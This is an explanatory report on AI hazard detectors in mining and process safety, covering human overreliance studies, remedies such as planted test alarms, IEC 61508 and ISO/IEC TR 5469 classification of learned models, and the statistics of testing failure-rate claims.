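In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested an AI assistant in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. They had 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, run the simulated plant. One group had a basic alarm system. A second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, a third had that system and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus the AI assistant, which detected faults early and suggested how to respond.

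The assistant helped with two simpler faults, in the pressure control and the nitrogen supply. Participants who had it reacted faster and restored normal pressure sooner than those with only the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes participants had to keep the reactor from overheating. The assistant's only statistically significant effect in that scenario was that participants acknowledged more alarms.

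Filtering the alarms seemed to help during the flood. Fewer participants with filtering than with the basic system let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034). But Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The assistant never gave wrong advice in the three scenarios, so the experiment doesn't measure overreliance.

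*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested factory workers at Siemens, who each checked 200 product images for defects, and 113 radiologists, who each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. The study compared people who saw only an AI score for each image with people who also saw a heatmap highlighting the areas that most influenced the score.

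The table gives average results. Balanced accuracy is the average of people's accuracy on defective (or diseased) cases and their accuracy on clear cases.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Workers: wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Radiologists: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
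| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiologists: wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

Workers who saw only the score found fewer defects than the AI would have found alone. They overruled most of its wrong predictions, but also some of its correct ones. Workers who also saw a heatmap performed slightly better than the AI alone. With or without a heatmap, the radiologists found many lesions that the AI missed. Neither experiment included people working without AI, so the results don't show how much the AI itself helped.

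*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 points, the team would score 2.3 points lower.

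Teams of people and AI usually outperformed people working alone. They also tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, which fits the radiologists' success at finding lesions. For a mine that now relies on drivers' eyesight, the comparison with people alone matters most. If the mine could brake automatically, it would also matter whether involving the driver leads to better decisions than using the detector alone.

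Laboratory studies may exaggerate overreliance. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found evidence of overreliance in nine studies and no evidence in four. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The four that found none all used experts on tasks like those in their jobs. Experts may check more carefully because their decisions matter to them, but an hour-long experiment can't show how they behave after months of correct advice.

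### Remedies for overreliance

Showing operators the model's confidence score is the simplest remedy, but a score of 0.95 can mislead when hazards are rarer than in the training data or site conditions have changed. The Siemens workers who saw only a score also did worse than the AI alone. A mine could instead tell drivers how often recent alarms at the site were real. This may work best with trained users. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy responded more strongly than members of the public to evidence about a system's error rates and testing.

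Explaining an AI's recommendations can increase or reduce people's overreliance on them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more of the AI's recommendations, right or wrong. The human-AI teams were no more accurate than when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone.

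This may be why heatmaps helped the Siemens workers overrule wrong predictions but did not help the radiologists. The workers also had a picture of a faultless product to compare with the highlighted part, while a radiologist has no such picture of the same patient's healthy lungs. On a loader, a box around a suspected person is an explanation the driver can check at a glance. But when the detector misses someone, it draws no box, so the driver has nothing to check.

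*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance. Independent judgments are valuable because people and models make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either alone.

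Recording an independent judgment first takes time. The Siemens workers took about five seconds per picture, and at that speed an operator would need almost 14 hours to review 10,000 clips. Control room operators could instead judge the clips that triggered an alarm, mixed with some that did not so that they can't assume every clip is suspicious. A loader driver has no time to record a judgment first.

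Training with planted failures lets people experience a system's mistakes before an accident. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people on a simulated process-control task. Participants who had seen the decision aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

During everyday work, airport software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this lets screeners see threats more often and gives them regular feedback. A mine could do the same with recorded clips of hazards. In the example above, five planted alarms per shift would raise the share of alarms that show a hazard from about 1% to 6%.

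Planted clips also measure how operators respond. If operators catch 80 of 100 planted hazards, their true detection rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Some clips should arrive without an alarm, to test whether operators notice a hazard the detector missed. Before anyone stops a conveyor belt, the software must reveal that the clip was planted.

### Comparing aided and unaided people

People without a detector also miss hazards, especially rare ones. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson found that security professionals failed to detect fake identity cards when the fakes were rare (*When experience does not promote expertise*, 2021). A detector that people sometimes trust too much could still save lives if they would miss more hazards without it.

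*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared inspectors with a model on 33,819 real security X-rays. The inspectors missed 840 of 8,627 prohibited items (9.7%) and the model missed 339 (3.9%). These counts leave out items that both missed, so the true miss rates are higher.

On a loader, the comparison depends on how the detector changes the driver's behaviour. Let R be the detector's recall, a the chance that the driver avoids a person when the alarm sounds, and s the chance that the driver avoids them when it doesn't. The share of people the driver fails to avoid is

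M = R (1 − a) + (1 − R)(1 − s)

Suppose an unaided driver fails to avoid 10% of the people who appear in the loader's path. With a detector, R and a are both 95%, but the driver looks around less, so s is only 50%. M then falls from 10% to about 7%. If false alarms lower a to 90%, M rises to 12%, which is worse than having no detector.

Distribution shift can have the same effect. In the earlier example of two sites, dust cut a detector's recall from 95% to 74%. If the driver keeps the habits learned in clear tunnels, M rises from about 7% to 17%. An unaided driver would miss more people in dust too, so the mine would have to measure drivers with and without the detector in the same conditions.

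A control room is usually better off with a detector than without one. The Xinglongzhuang mine, for example, has 512 video feeds, far more than a few people can watch. Even if operators look at a feed only after an alarm, the detector can direct them to hazards they would otherwise have missed.

### When a human decision counts as protection

A person can prevent an accident only if they have time to notice the alarm, judge it and act. Suppose the loader travels at 10 km/h and brakes at 2 m/s², and the detector and brakes together take 0.5 seconds to respond. The table is based on a driver who needs another 1.5 seconds to react, and two more to check whether the alarm is real.

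| Response | Time before braking | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | 0.5 s | 3.3 m |
| Driver brakes at once | 2.0 s | 7.5 m |
| Driver checks first | 4.0 s | 13.0 m |

If a miner steps out 5 metres ahead of a vehicle, the automatic stop can prevent a collision but the driver can't. At 10 metres, the driver can stop in time only by braking without first checking whether the alarm is real. A driver used to false alarms is likely to check first, and would hit the miner.

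An earlier alarm gives the driver more time but causes more false alarms, because the danger may pass by itself, as *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out. For example, a miner 13 metres away may step into a side tunnel before the loader arrives. Time pressure could also affect the driver's judgment, although *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds the evidence inconclusive on whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow an automated system.

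A drilling crew often has minutes to respond to a kick alarm, so it can check the pit level and the outflow before acting, although more fluid enters the well while it checks. The crew's judgment can provide real protection as long as the crew can read those gauges independently of the model, has the authority to act, and isn't dealing with dozens of other alarms.

The mine should count the loader driver's response as protection only when the driver has the 7.5 metres needed to stop, and only at the success rate measured in realistic trials. Those trials should include the usual number of false alarms, because a driver who expects a test will probably brake faster than one near the end of a ten-hour shift. Describing the detector as advisory does not shorten the stopping distance, though it may change the mine's legal duties, which a later section covers.

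## IEC 61508 and the place of learned models in a safety function

A mine operator that relies on a loader's detector to apply the brakes must show that the automatic stop will work when needed. IEC 61508 sets out how to show this for electronic safety systems in general. Its method depends on a written statement of what the equipment should do, and nobody can write a complete statement for a network trained on images.

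### From hazard to safety integrity level

IEC 61508 has seven parts. Parts 1 to 4 contain the requirements and definitions, and Parts 5 to 7 give guidance. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), lecture material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains the work as a life cycle of 16 phases, from the first concept to decommissioning.

Engineers first assess how dangerous the "equipment under control", here the loader, would be without its safety systems. They ask what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. One hazardous event is the loader hitting a person on foot.

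The next step compares this risk with the risk the mine can tolerate. Suppose the driver fails to notice a person in the loader's path once every two years, and each time the loader hits them. If the mine tolerates at most one such collision in 100 years, the required risk reduction factor is

RRF = 0.5 / 0.01 = 50

Non-electronic measures can provide some of this reduction. If a separate walkway cut dangerous encounters to one every 20 years, the factor would fall from 50 to 5.

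Without the walkway, the mine needs a safety function, such as "stop the loader before it reaches a person in its path", that reduces the risk by a factor of 50. The function may fail at most once in every 50 times it is needed, which is an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of no more than 0.02. IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
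|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The loader's stop needs SIL 1. The PFD column applies to functions needed less than once a year on average. If the driver failed to notice people more often than that, the mine would use the last column. A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 114 years of continuous operation.

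Even SIL 1 is hard for a camera model to meet. YOLOv8s missed 12% of the miners in Essien and Frimpong's individual images. If the loader's stop function failed as often, its risk reduction factor would be about 8, which is too low for SIL 1.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the complete safety function, from the camera to the brakes. A detector alone does not have a SIL, but its supplier can provide evidence for a mine to use in its own safety case.

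### Random and systematic failures

After setting the SIL, engineers need evidence against two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures come from parts that wear out or break at unpredictable times, such as a relay that sticks. If a part has λ dangerous hidden failures per hour and technicians test it every τ hours, then approximately

PFD = λτ / 2

A relay with two such failures per million hours and a yearly test has a PFD of about 0.009. Testing it every six months halves the PFD, and adding a second, independent relay lowers it much further.

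A systematic failure has a definite cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing, procedures or documentation can remove it. Suppose a programmer enters the loader's level-ground braking distance and forgets to allow for ramps. Every loader with that software will brake too late on every steep ramp, no matter how often its relays are tested.

The draft third edition of Part 1 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be calculated. The standard therefore controls these failures by requiring engineers to write a specification, review each design step against it, test the result and submit it to an independent assessment. Engineers who meet all the requirements for a safety integrity level (SIL) may claim its target failure figure.

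The required methods become stricter as the SIL rises. For example, Lundteigen's summary of the programming language rules lists automated checking of error-prone code as "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and SIL 4, with no recommendation at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

A learned detector can fail randomly, for instance when a faulty memory chip changes one of its parameters, and the usual hardware methods cover such failures. Most of its errors, however, are systematic. A trained network with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same frame. If it misses a miner lying on the ground because the training pictures showed nobody in that posture, it will probably miss the next one too, and so will every copy on the mine's other loaders.

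Recall can make these errors look random, because it is a percentage. But the chance comes mainly from which situations the loader meets. If a share q_i of the people it encounters are in situation i, and the detector misses a share m_i of them, then

miss rate = Σ_i q_i m_i

Suppose the detector misses everyone who is lying down and 1% of everyone else. If 2% of people are lying down, it misses about 3% of people. After a roof fall, 30% might be lying down, and it would miss about 31%. A relay's failure rate also varies with heat and vibration, but engineers can usually measure those effects in advance.

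Duplicating the equipment works well for relays but does little against these errors. A second computer running the same detector on the same frames protects only against a hardware fault in the first.

### The missing specification

Conventional safety software starts from a requirement that engineers can break down into smaller ones. In Lundteigen's example, the software must shut down a reactor when the pressure is high. Engineers specify which instrument measures the pressure, which controller runs the shutdown logic and which valve closes. A reviewer can trace the valve command back to the original requirement and find any step that is wrong or missing.

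The mine can specify that its detector must stop the loader before it reaches a person in its path. The next requirement would have to define what a person looks like in pixel values. The mine uses a learned model because nobody knows how to write that definition.

According to clause 9.2.1 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI in safety functions, the choice of training data, together with the loss function, takes the place of a specification. The requirements are implicit in thousands of pictures, so a reviewer has no individual statements to check.

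Using training images in place of a written specification weakens almost every other defence against systematic failures. A reviewer could notice that a written list of postures omits "lying down", but the same gap is much harder to see in 7,000 pictures. A wrong label acts as a wrong requirement. Inspecting the program helps little, because the code that runs the network can be correct while its millions of learned parameters are not.

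Corrections to a learned model are also hard to isolate. Engineers usually design conventional software so that they can test each safeguard separately. But if the mine adds pictures of people lying down to the training data, retraining changes the whole network and may affect how well it detects people standing in mist. The mine therefore has to repeat all its tests, including those for situations it did not mean to change.

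A partial specification can help. The mine could require the detector to find any person who is at least 30% visible and within 15 metres, in any posture and any clothing worn on site. Testers can check this requirement, and reviewers can look for cases it leaves out, such as a person under a tarpaulin. Clause 8.4.1 of TR 5469 suggests combining a very detailed specification with training data that covers the whole environment. But a network can pass every test of such a requirement and still fail on an untested image.

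In the 1980s, many objected to programmable controllers in safety systems because software was harder to understand than wired relays and could hide faults for years. Lundteigen recounts how industry then developed ways to use the controllers safely, which led to the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. This history is a reason not to treat today's obstacles to learned models as permanent. The comparison is incomplete, though, because a controller's program, unlike a learned model, was always a list of instructions that someone could read and compare with a specification.

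The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, concludes in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that AI methods differ greatly from those that safety standards recommend. Developers will have to make up for the difference with other safety arguments, and there is no general agreement yet on good practice.

### AI in the 2010 edition

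IEC published the current edition of IEC 61508 in April 2010, before deep neural networks became the usual tool for recognizing images. Part 3, on software, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in Table A.2, which grades techniques for software architecture. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the engineering blog of the chipmaker Analog Devices, AI is "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, and the standard makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

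"Not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, but a developer can still use it if they justify the choice during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

The words "fault correction" also limit what the entry covers. The entry appears among methods for coping with faults while a program is running, such as retrying a failed operation or continuing with fewer functions. An AI program of this kind might work out how to keep a plant safe after a sensor fails. A person detector does not correct faults, so on a literal reading the entry does not cover it.

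Experts read the edition as more restrictive than its literal text. Lundteigen writes that it "does not permit" AI, and Analog Devices treats the table entry as guidance on AI in general. The literal reading gives a developer little practical advantage, because the detector is still software in a safety function and the rest of Part 3 applies to it.

Lundteigen lists four properties from Part 3 that are difficult to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. These difficulties would remain even if IEC deleted the entry on AI.

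### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 gives developers a way to describe what AI does in a system and how well existing methods can deal with it. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements that a product could be certified against.

The usage level describes the AI's role. The examples in the last column apply the definitions to the loader.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
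|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A detector that applies the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make decisions automatically | A model that reports mud on the lens to a technician |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that writes code for the automatic brakes |
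| B2 | Used only during development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A tool that helps to develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A planner that sends loaders along busier or quieter roads |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An ore-counting model on a separate computer |

The technology class describes whether developers can show that the AI has the properties a safety function needs:

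- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are sufficient to develop and review it.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that make up the difference.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not sufficient, and no known methods make up the difference.

One product can contain parts in different classes. The code libraries that run a neural network can be in class I, while the learned network is more likely to be in class II or III.

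A model that learns from data can still belong to class I. Suppose a kick detector has learned only two numbers: how far the outflow may exceed the inflow, and for how long. Engineers can read both numbers, compare them with the physics of the well and verify them like any other settings, which they cannot do with the millions of parameters in a camera model.

TR 5469 then combines the two scales in a table, shortened here because its entries are the same for all levels from A1 to C.

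| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing standards apply | A suitable set of requirements is needed | No suitable properties and methods known |
| D | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply |

In the table, levels A1 to C are for models that do all their learning during development, and only level D allows for learning in use. The mud-loss model described earlier adds its own confident predictions to its training data, so the table would not cover it if a rig used it in a safety function. Each update could change behaviour that engineers had already tested.

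For class II, TR 5469 leaves the developer to work out most of the requirements. It divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and processing new inputs. For each stage, the developer chooses the properties it should have, then methods to achieve them, and finally criteria for accepting the result.

For the loader, a criterion for the data might be a minimum number of pictures of each posture. A criterion for the learning stage could be a minimum recall for each posture, measured in tunnels that supplied no training pictures, and one for the processing stage could be a maximum delay of 0.2 seconds. These figures, which TR 5469 does not provide, have to form part of an overall argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

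### The loader's detector in its three roles

The same detector, with the same parameters, can have a different usage level in each of its roles.

The detector's level is A1 when it stops the loader and the mine relies on that stop to reduce risk. Its technology class depends on the evidence. A developer has a case for class II if they know where the training pictures came from, have defined the working conditions and can justify suitable tests. A mine that buys a detector as a sealed product, with no information about its training, may be unable to identify methods that would show the necessary properties. For that mine, the detector is in class III until the supplier provides more information.

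The alarm is harder to classify. If the mine counts the driver's response to the buzzer as protection, the detector is part of the safety function. Level A1 is the safer choice, although A2 seems to fit because the driver decides whether to brake. The model alone determines whether the buzzer sounds, and if the buzzer stays silent, the driver has no alarm to judge. The case for A1 is even stronger when the driver has no time to check.

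The camera alarm could instead be an extra aid, with a magnetic proximity system providing the safety function. The detector would then be at level C, for which TR 5469 gives the example of AI that changes how often a safety system is needed. In the previous section's example, the driver failed to avoid 10% of people without an alarm and about 7% with one, but 12% when false alarms were frequent. With frequent false alarms, the magnetic system would therefore have to act 20% more often than with no camera alarm.

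A screen that only advises the driver is also at level C if the mine claims no risk reduction from it. It is not at level D, even though it has no connection to the brakes, because a driver who watches the screen may look through the windscreen less often, which would place more demands on the other safeguards. If the mine removed another safeguard because the screen was there, it would be relying on the screen, and level C would no longer apply.

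Moving the detector from A1 to C reduces what the mine has to prove about it, because the safety claim then rests on a conventional system. But the claim covers only what that system can do, so if the system is magnetic, the claim excludes anyone without the wearable device.

Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect that AI will rarely become part of a safety function in the process industry. They see more use for it as an assistant, for example in classifying equipment failures or finding conflicting assumptions in a hazard analysis. Putting AI inside a safety function would add life-cycle phases that existing standards do not cover, including data preparation, training, monitoring for distribution shift and deciding when to retrain.

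### KAN's criticism of the classification

KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardization, published a critique while TR 5469 was still a draft. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of the research institute IFA object that the usage levels do not reflect the application's actual risk. A detector that stops a 30-tonne loader and one that stops a small, slow cleaning robot are both at level A1, although a miss by the first is far more likely to kill someone.

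Steimers and Bömer also object to the report's technology classes, which depend on whether standards can deal with a technology and not on the technology's own features. This is close to circular, because the report exists to make up for standards that fail to address AI. They suggest that the classes would be better based on the properties in clause 8, such as the degree of automation and how well people can understand the model. They still consider the report's account of AI-specific risks valuable.

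The published version kept both scales, but a note now describes the factors in clause 8 as highly relevant to the classification. That partly answers the second objection, though the note doesn't explain how to weigh the factors.

IEC 61508 partly resolves the first objection. Its hazard analysis already accounts for the risk of the application and expresses it as a SIL, so the usage level does not need to measure that risk again. The loader and the cleaning robot could share level A1 and have different SILs. But the table in TR 5469 does not include the SIL. It gives the same entry for a class II model at SIL 1 and at SIL 3, so a developer cannot use it to find out how much more evidence SIL 3 requires.

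### The third edition and TS 22440

IEC has been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508 that refers to AI more directly. Voting on the final text of its Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's project entries still list both parts as in development. The 2010 edition therefore remains current in early December 2026.

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* forecasts publication in early 2027. Its timetable is partly out of date, since it dates to 2026 an earlier vote that took place in 2025, but the forecast is plausible now that the final vote has closed.

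The 2025 draft of Part 1 used the technology classes from TR 5469 to define its scope. It covered class I software, but covered class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It did not extend the same coverage to class III. A note allowed developers to apply a SIL to the hardware that runs software of any class, so a computer could meet SIL 2 while the detector running on it had no accepted route to the same level.

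The draft of Part 3, reproduced on BSI's consultation page, was less clear about scope. The relevant sentence named all three classes but appeared to be missing words, so it could be read as covering class III as well. Developers should not base a design on either draft, because both carried a warning that the text could change.

IEC's short summaries of the final text do not settle the matter. The Part 1 summary mentions a "clarification" of AI and software technology classes but does not repeat the condition for class II. The Part 3 summary mentions a separate annex on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, this phrase refers to software configured by data, such as a description of a railway layout, so the annex may be unrelated to machine learning.

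ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440 in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. The proposal covers the same three uses as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Unlike TR 5469, Part 1 of TS 22440 will contain requirements that an assessor can check.

According to ISO/IEC's project records, work on the requirements was registered in May 2024, and the examples in Part 3 were still in committee draft when their comment period closed in April 2026.

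If the final third edition of IEC 61508 keeps the 2025 condition, a class II detector will need both that edition and TS 22440, but the third edition could appear before TS 22440 is finished. For now, a developer who wants the loader's detector to apply the brakes has to work from the 2010 edition, use TR 5469 as guidance, and persuade an assessor that the additional methods are sufficient.

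## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

In the earlier example, the loader's automatic stop is allowed to fail in at most 2% of its encounters with people. The mine can test this by staging encounters and counting the failures. Testing against a 2% limit takes only a few hundred encounters, but they have to be independent of each other and representative of conditions in the mine.

### The basic calculation

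Suppose the stop fails in each encounter with probability p, regardless of what happened in the others. The chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, a system with a failure rate of p must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3 / p. The table also shows how many encounters the mine needs if it allows one or two failures.

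| Claimed failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The mine has to choose the number of permitted failures before the test starts. If it extends the test to 236 encounters after one failure in the first 149, a system that fails too often gets a second chance to pass, and the confidence drops below 95%.

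A short test can also reject a good system. If the true failure rate is 1%, half the permitted rate, the stop has only a 22% chance of completing 149 encounters without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore recommends choosing a test size that limits both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. For the loader, a test of 1,000 encounters that allows up to 12 failures would pass a stop with a 1% failure rate about 80% of the time and still reject one with a 2% failure rate at least 95% of the time.

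For a function in continuous use, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), where λ is the failure rate per hour. A claim of at most one dangerous failure per million hours therefore needs about 3 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence. Twenty loaders that each run 5,000 hours a year would take 30 years to reach that total. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives 4.6 million hours for 99% confidence.

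### From frames to encounters

A detector's recall per frame can make its failure rate per encounter look extremely low. Suppose recall is 85% and the loader has ten frames in which to detect a person. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten would be

0.15¹⁰ ≈ 0.000000006

or about 6 in a billion. But suppose dust or a roof support hides the person throughout 5% of encounters. The detector then misses at least 5% of people, about nine million times as many. Recall per frame could still be 85%, because the detector might find people in 89.5% of the frames from all other encounters.

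For the same reason, ten thousand frames from one shift amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent tests. At 25 frames a second, they could come from 40 encounters of ten seconds each. If the detector found the person in every encounter, the mine could claim only that the miss rate is at most 7.2%. Treating the frames as independent would lower that bound to 0.03%. Even 40 may be too many, because the encounters might involve the same six miners, in the same vests and the same air.

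Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model dependence between tests using the overall failure probability x and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one did. When λ = 1, all the tests succeed or fail together, so the chance of passing n tests is 1 − x for any n. Suppose heavy dust makes the detector miss everyone on 5% of shifts. A test on a single shift then has a 95% chance of missing the problem, whether it uses a hundred frames or a million.

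The mine should therefore spread its 149 encounters over different days, tunnels, people and postures.

### Conditions that the formula needs

Part 7 of IEC 61508 gives similar calculations for software with a record of use. Ladkin and Littlewood warn that developers often want to "put in the numbers" from their logs, but that this generally doesn't work because the logs don't meet the formula's conditions.

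One condition for a failure-rate claim is that future inputs have the same distribution as the test inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be "identical" rather than "similar", and give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. If a rare input in a new application switches that mode on, the software will fail, however long it ran without that input before. A new reflective vest could similarly cause a person detector to fail.

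The failure probability must also stay constant, and testers must notice every failure. If reviewers noticed only half of the loader's failures, the mine would need 299 encounters without a recorded failure instead of 149. Testers can't find every failure from an alarm log, because it doesn't record the people the loader failed to detect.

### The classic limits

Testing cannot support the strictest failure-rate claims because it would take too long. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single test system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

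Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free test says about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To be confident of a million failure-free hours after such a test, an observer would essentially have to believe in that figure beforehand.

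The lowest failure probability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. Readers often cite Littlewood and Strigini's paper for a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000, but in their look back after 20 years, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set one. Testing can readily support a 2% claim for the loader, while a claim in the SIL 4 range, at one failure in 10,000 demands, needs about 30,000 independent encounters. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 "highly recommends" statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, although it also recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

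### Adding earlier evidence

Bayesian methods combine test results with what an assessor already believes, but few assessors can justify a complete probability distribution for an unknown failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only that the assessor state a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a development goal ε. The method then finds the most pessimistic distribution that fits this statement.

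If b is the highest acceptable failure rate, the worst case is a probability θ that the rate is exactly ε and a probability 1 − θ that it is just above b. After n encounters without a failure, the confidence that the rate is acceptable is

c = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

If the assessor is already 80% confident that the loader's stop fails in at most 0.5% of encounters, reaching 95% confidence in the 2% limit takes 103 encounters. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, it takes 194, more than the 149 from the basic formula. The reduction in testing therefore depends on earlier evidence, such as tests of a similar detector in comparable tunnels.

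If an assessor doubts that test results are independent, a long run without failures can eventually lower confidence in a failure-rate claim. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor allows a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures starts to look like evidence that the tests are too easy or that nobody is noticing the failures.

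Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that the fall doesn't occur for simple software that might contain no faults. That exception doesn't apply to learned detectors, because nobody expects them to be perfect.

### Weighted tests, simulation and separate layers

Random testing spends most of its effort on ordinary cases. If 2% of the people in the loader's path are lying down, a random set of 149 encounters will include about three of them. The mine can stage more of these cases and correct for the difference by giving each miss a weight:

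weight = share of such cases on site / share in the test

Suppose half of 300 staged encounters involve a person lying down. The detector misses 30 of these 150 people and none of the others. Each miss has a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, so the estimated miss rate on site is 30 × 0.04 / 300 = 0.4%. The test also shows that the detector misses one in five people lying down, which three random cases could easily fail to reveal. The 0.4% estimate depends on the assumption that 2% of encounters on site involve a person lying down, and that share might be far higher after a roof fall.

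Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends it because labelling real data takes so long. As Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011, confidence in the results then depends on confidence in the simulator and in the software that decides whether each result is correct. If 1% of real encounters involve a kind of glare that the simulator leaves out, and the detector misses every person in those encounters, a million simulated encounters without a miss would not reveal the 1% miss rate.

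Independent layers of protection also reduce the number of tests. Suppose the camera system and a magnetic proximity system each pass 59 encounters without a failure, which supports a failure rate of at most 5% for each. If they fail independently, both fail in at most 0.25% of encounters. The mine has used 118 tests, while testing that figure directly would take 1,197. (The chance that both 5% limits hold is only about 90%, because each has 95% confidence.)

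But suppose both systems use the same brake valve, which sticks in 1% of stops. The combined failure rate is then at least 1%, and the valve has a 31% chance of never sticking in 118 tests.

Butler and Finelli give a more extreme example, in which two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures are then about a thousand times as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently, yet a 100-year test would probably show none. The mine therefore needs engineering evidence that the layers share no cause of failure, in addition to test results.

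A mine can also begin with a smaller claim. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for aircraft. The first claim covers only about six months and a small fleet, and each failure-free period supports a claim for a longer period and more aircraft. The mine could start with two loaders on a quiet road while keeping its existing safeguards. Someone would have to review the video for people the model missed.

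### Recent work on learned perception

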